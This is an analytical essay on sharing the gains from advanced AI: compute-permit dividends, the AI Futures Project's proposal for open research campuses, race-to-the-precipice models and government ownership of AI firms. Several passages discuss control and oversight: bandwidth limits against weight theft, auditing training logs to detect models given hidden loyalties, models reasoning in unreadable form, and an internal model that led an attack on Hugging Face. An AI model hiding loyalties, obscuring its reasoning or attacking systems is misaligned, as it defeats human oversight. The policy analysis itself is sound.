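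Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that pays for a UBI linked to permit revenue. It would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies would have to pay before they built anything. Enforcement also looks feasible for compute. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new centre. Robots would probably be harder to count, because companies could spread them over many sites.

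According to Rodriguez and Cox, GDP in the scenario is growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, the caps limit growth to one doubling a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the announcement of the AI Futures Project. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the dividend starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035.

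These figures describe what the scenario's authors think would follow if governments adopted the plan. They do not expect governments to do so, and put the chance of anything like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

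Paying $45,000 to each of 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion, close to 40 per cent of present American output. Paying them $1 million each would cost $270 trillion, more than twice current world output. The dividend rises 22-fold in three years, while output that doubles every year rises eightfold, so the permit revenue paid to citizens would have to become nearly three times as large a share of output.

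Judging by the model, permits could raise so much revenue because a cap makes hardware scarce. Scarcity raises hardware owners' share of income, so companies will pay more for permission to build. But it also hurts workers, who in the earlier table earn 50 if hardware grows as fast as cognitive work and 2 if it does not grow at all. Output is five times higher in the first case. A strict cap therefore makes the dividend easier to fund and more necessary. The AI Futures Project accepts slower growth because it wants time to solve alignment.

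Who gains from this scarcity depends on the terms of the permits. If governments gave permits away, the companies that received them would keep the permits' value. If governments sold permanent permits in 2032, the buyers would keep most of any rise in value over the next three years. Permits that expired after a year or two would let the public collect more of that rise.

In Trammell and Ho's ranking, the dividend gives citizens no more control than UBI. Most Americans would live on permit fees that the government collected and could later spend on something else. Citizens would have more control if each received an equal number of short-term permits to lease to companies. Companies would then have to pay citizens directly for permission to build, and new construction would slow if enough people refused.

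## Radical transparency: opening AI research to everyone

People who receive an AI dividend, or even own shares in AI companies, may still know very little about what those companies are building. Radical transparency would share that knowledge. Its most ambitious version is total research transparency, which the AI Futures Project made a founding principle of its Plan A scenario. Companies would publish the code, experiments and training runs behind their newest models. They would still keep some data secret. Above all, they would keep the model weights secret, because anyone who copies these learned numbers has the trained model.

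### What companies must disclose now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public does not see those summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

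New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and allow companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. The European Union has stronger powers to investigate companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, ask for access to source code and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But its officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

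Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, helped start this debate in October 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Although they disagreed about that bill, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball jointly proposed four measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The laws above include some of these measures.

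| Proposal in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability in a model, even before release | Not law. California gets confidential summaries of the risks from internal models |
| Publish the goals and principles that a model's training is meant to instil | Not law. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents by choice |
| Publish safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe | Partly law. SB 53 requires a general framework and summaries of risk assessments |
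| Protect employees who report dangers or broken laws | Law in California, but mainly for staff who work on safety risks |

Even if all four were law, outsiders would mostly see a company's conclusions, not the research behind them. Kokotajlo and Ball deliberately didn't ask for more. A company would have had to announce that a model had gained a capability, perhaps anonymously through a government institute, but would not have had to explain how the model gained it. By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted the public to see that as well.

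Current limits on access to company information hampered METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, when it studied the risk of loss of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to decide in advance what to ask and show how each question related to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group within METR could discuss them, because the companies had not yet decided what to remove from the published version. When METR could consult other experts, they raised points that its staff had missed.

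### How an open research centre would work

The AI Futures Project proposes separating the use of AI from research on it. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers, accepting any request but releasing only answers from approved models. Research data centres would run the experiments and training that produce new models. Technology companies would still own and operate these data centres, but several companies would share each research campus. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that their logs were complete.

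Each campus would have three databases. The closed one would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details, and nobody could look at it directly, not even the company's researchers. The internal one would hold everything else, including the code, people's instructions to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Only people on the campus could read it directly. The public one would record everything that entered or left the campus. Someone at home could ask an AI to search the internal database and write a report, which would also become public.

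Data could leave a campus at only about one megabyte a second, which is roughly the text of a long novel. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a copy of whatever they took out would go into the public database. The limit is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, which take up a great deal of space. Code is small enough that the limit would hardly restrict it.

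Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that copying the weights out over the network would take decades. The time depends on the model's size and how much of the connection a thief could use. The sizes in the table are only illustrative, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes.

| Size of the weights | Time using the whole connection | Time using 1% of it |
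|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6 years |
| 20 terabytes | 8 months | 63 years |
| 200 terabytes | 6 years | 630 years |

So the limit would not be enough if someone could take over the whole connection for a month. But a thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that anyone can inspect, and could probably use only a small part of that traffic. Companies would also need a faster connection to move finished weights from the research centres to the inference centres. Guarding that connection may matter more than the one-megabyte limit.

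Anyone could buy computing time on a research campus and get the same access as a company's own researchers. A university group could test a half-trained model or follow a training run as it happened. A rich company could still run far more experiments because it could buy more computing time.

Under the auction, everyone gets the data once one bidder has paid, so people may wait for somebody else to pay, and information with no commercial use might never leave the campus. A government could fix this fairly cheaply by reserving some capacity for universities, journalists and courts.

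### Why the weights would stay secret

Supporters of open AI usually ask companies to release the weights. Plan A would make nearly everything public except the weights, and would ban releasing the weights of further advanced models. One reason is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards with some further training (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

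Published code is harder to misuse than published weights because a criminal would still need to train a model. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Training a finished model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less computing power than building a new model that never refuses. The AI Futures Project also argues that outsiders can learn more about a model from its code and training data than from its weights, which are for now numbers that nobody can read.

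Several readers disputed the second point. One preferred to have the weights, because researchers already have a reasonable number of methods for examining a model directly and far fewer for working from its code. Another thought the weights would matter more as companies train models more by trial and error, since the code does not show what a model has learned from its attempts. The reply's author admitted that the original wording was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could examine it. Outsiders would therefore see how a company trained its model but would have to trust another AI's account of much of the training data.

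The main reason to keep the weights secret is therefore to prevent misuse. Researchers could still run experiments on the model inside the campus, which would give them much of what they want from the weights without letting them leave with a copy.

### Filtered reports, sealed campuses and a shutdown

The AI Futures Project compares its proposal with three others. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secure site, and auditors would publish reports from which both governments could remove sensitive details. The researchers could go home, so they would carry ideas out in their heads. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and forbidding them to send any information out. Finished models could still go to customers under both schemes. A shutdown would ban large-scale AI research, so there would be nothing to disclose. Inspectors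 would only need to know where the chips were and check that nobody was using them for research.

| Proposal | What the public sees of the research | New models | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports by auditors | Yes | About 47% |
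| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research to see | No | No estimate |

The leak under total transparency is below 100 per cent because some progress is hard to pass on. Anyone can copy a better model design from a short description, but it is harder to copy a huge collection of training exercises or a method that works only on a very large number of chips. The AI Futures Project, whose researchers are not security experts, calls these figures very rough guesses and says it would like security experts to make their own.

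If the guesses are about right, nearly half of the progress would leak out even under filtered transparency. Opening everything would add another 20 percentage points, so a secret project would learn about 40 per cent more than it would from a filtered site, but the whole public could check the research. Sealing the campus would keep far more of the research secret, but outsiders would have to trust the few auditors inside, and researchers would have to live cut off from everyone else.

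The AI Futures Project chooses openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone with the opposite worry could accept all its estimates and still prefer a sealed campus. The AI Futures Project does not rule out a shutdown either. In the discussion under its announcement, Kokotajlo told a reader who wanted a shutdown that it might even be better than Plan A.

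### Checking what companies claim

A government may have to decide whether a new training method is too dangerous to allow. At present the people who understand the latest research mostly work for the company that wants to use the method. Officials could ask rival companies to check its claims. The rivals would have good reason to look for mistakes, but they would share the company's dislike of any industry-wide rule. If the research were public, officials could also read the work of academics, charities and foreign experts whom nobody had chosen in advance.

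Courts and legislatures would benefit too. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, a judge could look at the same evidence as the regulator. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives the example of export controls. The executive branch can already use them to stop a company from selling a model abroad, and the public cannot tell whether that model is more dangerous than its competitors' models.

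Openness would also let many more people work on safety. Most researchers who could help with alignment work outside the leading companies and cannot experiment on the newest models. It is hard to say how much faster they would make progress, since computing time would remain expensive and some alignment problems do not get easier with more people. Still, only one person has to spot a flaw in a safety case, so a large and varied group of readers has an advantage over a small team of auditors.

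Public records would be most useful against a company or government that wanted its AI to secretly obey a few insiders, for example to stage a coup. It would be much harder to give a model hidden loyalties if American and Chinese monitors had both checked a record of every training step. Plotters would also not know which records outsiders would examine, or how. This protection is incomplete because much of the training data would stay in the closed database.

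Some people in the industry like the direction, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Barak does not agree with the whole plan but loves its push for transparency and wider access, which he contrasts with the idea that safety means restricting the best models to companies, governments and chosen partners.

The AI Futures Project concedes that openness could discourage some safety research. A company that tests whether its models lie or disobey could no longer hide embarrassing results from customers, so it might choose tests that it expects its models to pass. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see such results. Requiring every company to run the same tests would reduce this problem, though somebody would have to keep the tests up to date.

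### Who would gain

Total research transparency shares the gains from AI by giving everyone valuable knowledge held by a few companies. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes spreading power across more companies and countries as part of the plan. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that other companies and countries would catch up naturally if research were public and progress were slower. In the scenario, AI has become an ordinary product by 2037, with many similar versions and something like a food ingredient list.

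This competition would help customers. If several companies in different countries sold equally good AI, none could charge much more than its costs, and no government could easily impose its propaganda on everyone by controlling one supplier. A hospital in a poor country might pay less for medical advice, and local companies could adapt published methods to local languages.

Radical transparency would not give anyone an income. Someone who lost her job to an AI system would still need money for rent, even if she could read the system's code. Plan A pays people separately, through its dividend from compute permits. The published knowledge would be most useful to people with technical skills and enough money to buy computing time, so engineers in India might gain a good deal while farm workers there gained only cheaper services.

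Much of the money AI companies lost under radical transparency would probably go to hardware owners. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income from AI software falls when software becomes abundant but chips do not. Publishing the research would make good software abundant sooner. The AI Futures Project expects Nvidia to keep making large profits under its plan, although it thinks AI companies would still be the biggest winners. If Growiec and colleagues are right, radical transparency would be another reason for a public fund to own chipmakers and data centres as well as AI developers.

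### What happens to trade secrets

Companies would object that they had paid for the research. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) lists trade secrets, innovation, privacy and national security among the reasons sceptics give for limiting AI transparency. Krier argues that compulsory disclosure would weaken property rights and give companies less reason to make new discoveries. He would rather spread AI by encouraging businesses to develop and use products based on it.

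The AI Futures Project accepts that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms and calls this "a feature, not a bug". It wants fewer such discoveries because they can't be undone and are hard to keep from secret projects. Under its plan, most AI progress would come from adding computing power, which governments can measure and limit. This answer is consistent for someone who thinks superintelligence is close and dangerous, but someone who expects AI to improve slowly and safely would see the loss of new ideas only as a drawback.

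Companies would still have some incentive to do research if they had to disclose it. A company that discovered a better method would understand it first, and its engineers might stay ahead for some months while others learned to use it. Companies could also compete on data, service and price. No one knows how much research would survive on those terms, because no government has ever forced a large industry to publish its work as it happened. Patents come closest, but they give inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing, and Plan A would offer companies nothing similar.

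Krier also cites Epoch AI's finding that better algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. He argues that published algorithms should therefore interest the public less. But the finding also weakens his own objection, because if chips matter more than ideas, a company with large data centres loses less by publishing its ideas, and a newcomer without chips gains less from reading them.

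### Secret projects and efficient algorithms

Secret projects would benefit from open research without sharing their own. Alexander reports an estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to monitored sites. A government that wanted to cheat could use some of the remaining 1.5 per cent, and under total transparency it would have access to most of the world's new methods.

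Researchers at the AI Futures Project estimate that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they put the chance that it would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. They put the chance that the agreement would dissolve or become much weaker by then at about 50 per cent. In *Additional research for Plan A*, they say that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

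The 10 per cent figure is the total risk with open research, so it does not show how much risk the openness adds. If the risk with filtered reports were 8 per cent, better regulation might justify the extra danger, but if it were 2 per cent, the increase would seem hard to justify. The AI Futures Project's estimates of leakage suggest that the risk with filtered reports lies between these figures, but they are not conclusive, because hidden projects also depend on chips, money and staff.

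A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement sees a worse danger, that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Inspectors at large data centres could not then stop people from using it. The reader points out that the field has advanced largely because researchers gave away their discoveries, including the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which Google published in 2017. He would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and punish anyone who passed it on, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons.

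Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that limits on speech are generally bad. He was open to the restrictions if there was political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method. Each could run a superintelligence without the other noticing, which would threaten the deal even though the public knew nothing. The reader conceded that this would still be very bad and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

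Secrecy also tends to work better against a country's own citizens than against foreign spies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its purpose from most of Congress while Soviet agents were sending its secrets to Moscow. This is a good reason to doubt that a company can hide its methods from a determined rival state. The argument is weaker for terrorists or small firms, which have no such spies.

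Openness becomes riskier over time. Alexander expects chips and algorithms to keep improving, so an AI that today needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only university equipment. An agreement to monitor large sites would then fail regardless of what companies had published, but publishing their methods would make this happen sooner. A government could later stop publication, but it could not take back what people had already learned.

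### A deal between rivals

The full proposal needs an agreement between the United States and China. If only American companies opened their research, China could copy it and keep its own work secret. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose the plan, since both would give their advantages to competitors. It is more hopeful that China would support the plan, since China would gain access to better research.

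A critic who exchanged views with the AI Futures Project likes the idea that outsiders should understand how companies train AI but thinks the agreement lacks a way to make decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning after its release, and foreign researchers notice at once. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, so the US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten each other and finally agree to a ban. The critic says a treaty is supposed to provide something better, especially a treaty under which each side could destroy the other's most valuable data centres.

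One of the scenario's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that even rivals who settle each dispute as it arises would do better with shared evidence. That seems right, because a government that can see a dangerous experiment may be able to bargain over it. But neither the US nor China is likely to risk its economy for a procedure that nobody has written yet.

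The critic also doubts that China would feel weak enough to sign. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. The reply was that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. Krier asks whether people understand how the Chinese state works when they promise that the Chinese public will see what regulators are doing. In China, publishing a company's code is much easier to imagine than publishing officials' reasons for their decisions.

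Openness about research could also come with more surveillance of ordinary users. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that conversations with a product such as ChatGPT should stay private. But according to the critic, the plan would let computing power equal to 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips run AI with no promise to delete users' data. Only 100,000, a millionth as many, could run with a full promise, and another 100 million with a weaker one. Governments would have physical access to all the computing power not covered by the full promise.

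The reply to the critic was that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that secret surveillance would be worse if a few companies kept racing. Krier received a similar answer. The AI Futures Project says that the US government can already see inside data centres, and that monitoring equipment would let the public and foreign governments see the same things. Yet a president who has to force a company to open its systems will face lawyers, press coverage and perhaps a judge. Equipment that is already in place makes further government access easier, so privacy would need legal protection before anyone installed it.

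Another reader thought that companies and governments had too much to lose and would obstruct or cheat. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does not require total transparency and is also compatible with filtered transparency. This makes the wider plan more realistic, but it also means that negotiators could drop total transparency, the most radical form of sharing, more easily than any other part.

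### Opening internal models to rivals

A narrower proposal from 2026, internal model transparency, would not need a treaty. A company that started using a new model for its own work would also have to let researchers at rival companies use it. The researchers would send requests to the model over the internet, as customers do, but would not get its weights, code or training data.

Companies already know how valuable this access is. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. Today Anthropic could use its unreleased model to build a better scientific AI and overtake DeepMind. If DeepMind could use the same model, it could combine it with its own data and stay ahead.

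The proposal is mainly meant to make companies less eager to automate AI research, since each would have to share the resulting tool. In the short run, it might speed up AI by helping slower companies catch up. It would also make it harder for one company to gain a lasting lead in secret, and rivals could check a model for dangerous behaviour before its public release. An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, and safety teams at other companies might have found its faults sooner. The proposal could also give independent evaluators such as METR access.

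This would do little to share the gains, though. A handful of rich companies would share their best tools with each other, and everyone else would have to wait for the products. The more immediate reforms listed in Plan A would do more for the public, because they would narrow the gap between the models companies use themselves and the ones they sell. They might also require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research.

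A law on internal models would have to say which companies count as rivals and who may join them later. It would also have to stop a company from giving competitors a weakened version or charging them an absurd price. If the regulator set the price too low, companies would have less reason to build the model. Checking that competitors get the same version the company uses is difficult, because the regulator would need its own access to the company's systems and people who know how to test them. The US government does not yet have enough of those people to enforce rules on internal models.

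## Whether sharing and openness make loss of control more or less likely

A scheme for sharing the gains from AI changes the chance of keeping control if it affects how fast companies race, how strictly governments regulate them or how voters feel about a delay. Such a scheme would also be a safety policy, for better or worse, and it would not make sense to postpone it until control was secure.

### Trading safety for speed

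*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

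A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then its chance of success. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that at s × (1 − e). The rival is indifferent between the two when

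s − D = s × (1 − e)

This simplifies to s = D ÷ e. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would gain by overtaking, so the leader chooses this level of safety, or full safety if D ÷ e is above 1. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When e is 0.4, for example, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.3. That would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6).

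### How much sharing would slow a race

A credible promise to share the gains would lower e, because the loser would get something. In the model, e depends on how much the loser gets compared with the winner. For two companies that cared only about money and valued every dollar equally, e would be 0.4 if the winner gave its rival 37.5 per cent of the gains and kept the rest. If the winner gave only 5 per cent, e would be about 0.95, which would raise the leader's safety from 0.20 to 0.21 when its lead is 0.2.

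A windfall clause that took money from the winner and gave the rival nothing would not lower e. Winning would be worth less, but losing would still be worth nothing, so the rival would have the same reason to take risks. Outside the model, a smaller prize might attract less investment and fewer competitors.

Most proposals for sharing the gains would pay citizens, not rival developers. A dividend for every American would hardly make Anthropic's shareholders less concerned about OpenAI winning. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggests that developers hold shares in each other, so that each gains from the others' success. Google already has a large stake in Anthropic and also runs its own AI laboratory, DeepMind. Senator Sanders's fund would go further by owning half of every large American AI company, so it would have little financial reason to care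 which of them won. Critics object to having one owner on the boards of rival companies because it could weaken competition, but weaker competition would also reduce the pressure to race.

These arrangements would do little to ease a race between countries. An American fund pays nothing to people in China, and a government may fear a rival's military power more than it wants a share of that rival's income. An agreement to lower e between the two governments would probably have to include assurances about how each would use its AI, as well as money.

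Small shares might still work better than the calculation suggests. Bostrom points out that on some theories of self-interest, getting any meaningful share of an enormous future fortune matters far more than getting a large one. A modest share could then lower e a great deal, but only if the loser trusted the winner to pay. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap gives rivals a reason to doubt that a winner would.

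Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams, unlike those in the model, may have different levels of enmity and only vague information about each other, and that they adjust their behaviour over time. The model also leaves out regulators and the possibility that one team's safety research helps another.

More seriously, the model assumes that every team knows the true risk. A chief executive who would rather lose to a rival than die in a disaster has an e well below 1, so she should already be fairly careful. If companies race because they think a disaster is unlikely, sharing profits will not correct their mistake. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this kind of mistake when it warns against presenting superintelligence as a prize.

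### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make a race more dangerous. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The table applies their formulas to two teams, each with a random capability between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is higher, capability matters more, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

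| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Development is safest in every case when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. Public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity between teams is high, but it can be much safer when enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keeping it private otherwise.

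AI companies can't return to complete ignorance of each other's capabilities, because they sell their models and anyone can test them. But they can still choose whether to reveal more about unreleased models. A law requiring companies to announce major new capabilities before release, as Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024, might make hostile rivals hurry. It would also warn governments and the public, who are not included in the theoretical model, and give them time to prepare. Bostrom calls the overall effect of this kind of openness mixed.

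### When rivals can copy the methods

Publishing code and research methods shows rivals how far behind they are and also helps them catch up. Bostrom expects openness to bring more developers close to the front and to leave computing power and data as the main differences between developers. In the race model, if publication cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 while e stayed at 0.4, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. Restoring it to 0.5 would require lowering e to 0.1.

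More competitors also increase the risk. With public capabilities, maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. Halving enmity would bring the risk for five teams back to about 67 per cent. A policy that brought in new competitors while sharing the gains between them could therefore leave the risk roughly unchanged.

Bostrom's main worry is that a leader in a close race risks being overtaken if it pauses. If a control method takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI is ready, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it, but one with a month's lead may lose that lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

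OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is some evidence that a company can hold back a model despite strong competition. But OpenAI had other models to sell, and delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead just before superintelligence.

Bostrom also sees safety benefits in openness. A developer gets much more feedback about whether its AI works than about whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders can correct some of that optimism, and they may care more about public safety than the developer does. Bostrom therefore thinks developers should share safety techniques and information about risks, provided this doesn't reveal too much about how to build stronger AI. He also welcomes openness about developers' goals and how they are governed.

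In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues more broadly for open research, saying that medicine and aviation progressed because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But many of aviation's safety lessons came from crashes, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Aviation authorities can also ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas publishing an AI company's research does not by itself stop the company from using it.

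The AI Futures Project thinks openness could reduce racing, because companies would gain little from finding new algorithms if they had to share them all immediately. Its example is the written reasoning that many current models produce before answering, which people can check for signs of bad behaviour. A company might get better results by letting its model reason in a form that people can't read, and each company has a reason to try this before its rivals do.

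Under total research transparency, everyone would see a company's attempt at a new method and could copy any improvement. The company would lose a useful safety check and gain no lasting advantage. If only auditors saw the research, the company could keep its advantage and would have a reason to persuade regulators that the new method was safe.

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project reach different conclusions largely because they assume different rules.

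| What rivals can see | No limits on development | A treaty limits development |
|---|---|---|
| Only each other's capabilities | Racing may increase or decrease, depending on enmity | Rivals can notice some violations, but have little evidence about the research itself |
| Capabilities and methods | Leads shrink, so leaders have less room to pause | New methods bring less advantage, and outsiders can check the research |

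In Bostrom's analysis, developers are free to use whatever they learn, whereas in the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China limit the pace of progress and the supply of compute, so a company that copies a method cannot simply use it to rush ahead. Without those limits, companies would still have a strong reason to race, though more over hardware than ideas, because the company with the most chips could do the most with the shared methods.

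The AI Futures Project estimates a 50 per cent chance that the agreement would dissolve or become much weaker by 2040. If that happened after years of open research, many developers would have nearly the same methods and leads would be small. The earlier openness would then make the new race more dangerous, unless alignment research had made enough progress to prevent a disaster.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

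A government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to let them release models quickly. Axios raises this concern about the proposed 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. A larger stake would increase this incentive, but it could also give the government enough votes to block a release.

The voting commission in Sanders's bill, for instance, would have a duty to promote public safety. Its directors might learn about a dangerous model before outside regulators did, and press for it to be held back without proving that the company had broken a law. A government with 5 per cent and no seat on the board would have the financial interest but little formal power as a shareholder.

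American environmental law offers some evidence on how governments treat publicly owned organisations. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and water utilities from 2010 to 2013, allowing for differences such as facility size and local poverty. In a summary for LSE, Konisky and Teodoro report that public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break air-pollution rules and 20 per cent more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public violators were 20 per cent less likely than private violators to be fined, but only 1 per cent less likely to receive a penalty of any kind. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones.

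These differences are modest, because about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the air rules in a typical year, and a 9 per cent increase on that is about one percentage point. But the pattern fits Konisky and Teodoro's explanation. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and a regulator cannot realistically threaten to close the navy. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal disputes over its Tellico Dam, Congress granted it an exemption.

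The conflict could be stronger for AI. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. With a federal AI fund, the same government would both collect the profits and regulate the companies. However, Konisky and Teodoro also think that public managers break rules because they need political approval to raise prices or spend more on compliance. A half-public AI company that still sold its services commercially would have less of that problem. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes one of them saying that privatisation is not the only solution, and mentions stronger incentives and help with compliance as alternatives.

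Tobacco is a closer comparison in one respect, because governments have owned companies whose profitable products harm the public. Ethiopia signed the international treaty on tobacco control in 2004 but took 11 years to pass a comprehensive law. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the government's ownership of the country's only tobacco producer among the reasons for the delay, along with a lack of political commitment. The government sold its stake to Japan Tobacco International in 2017. It may have come to see ownership as a conflict of interest, but financial difficulties and unrest may also have led to the sale, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*.

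In Bangladesh, senior civil servants have sat on the board of the local British American Tobacco company. People interviewed for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* said that these officials had duties to both the public and the shareholders, and pointed to the industry's favourable tax treatment as a sign of its influence. The interviews can't prove that the board seats caused the tax treatment, but they show how directors whom a government appoints to watch a company may end up defending it.

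The international evidence is less clear. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied 30 countries and found that those with more industry interference in policy had weaker tobacco controls. Among the countries where the state owned tobacco companies or was a major shareholder, it found no statistically significant link between interference and controls. This group was small, so the study could easily have missed a real link. The test also doesn't show whether governments that own tobacco companies regulate less strictly than other governments.

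Ministries may disagree about a state-owned company. *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) describes tensions over a tobacco law in a largely state-owned industry. The ministries of health, finance, and trade and industry all played important parts. A government that buys AI shares could reduce such conflict by giving the shares to one body and safety regulation to another with its own budget, though this would help less if the same president could pressure both.

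### Voters with an interest in AI profits

Even an independent regulator depends on laws that voters' representatives can change. If a payment to citizens depends on AI profits, a safety rule that lowers those profits also cuts voters' income. The table shows how a $12,000 annual payment would change if AI profits fell by a tenth, other incomes stayed the same and the government passed the whole loss on to recipients.

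| Source of the payment | Loss per adult per year |
|---|---|
| AI profits alone | $1,200 |
| An equal-rate tax on all income, with AI profits at 10% of income | $120 |
| The same tax, with AI profits at 40% of income | $480 |
| The same tax, with AI profits at 90% of income | $1,080 |

While most income comes from sources other than AI, funding a basic income from general taxation protects voters from a fall in AI profits. This protection largely disappears as AI comes to generate most income. A government could soften the effect by basing payments on average revenue over several years, so that one bad year would not cause a large cut.

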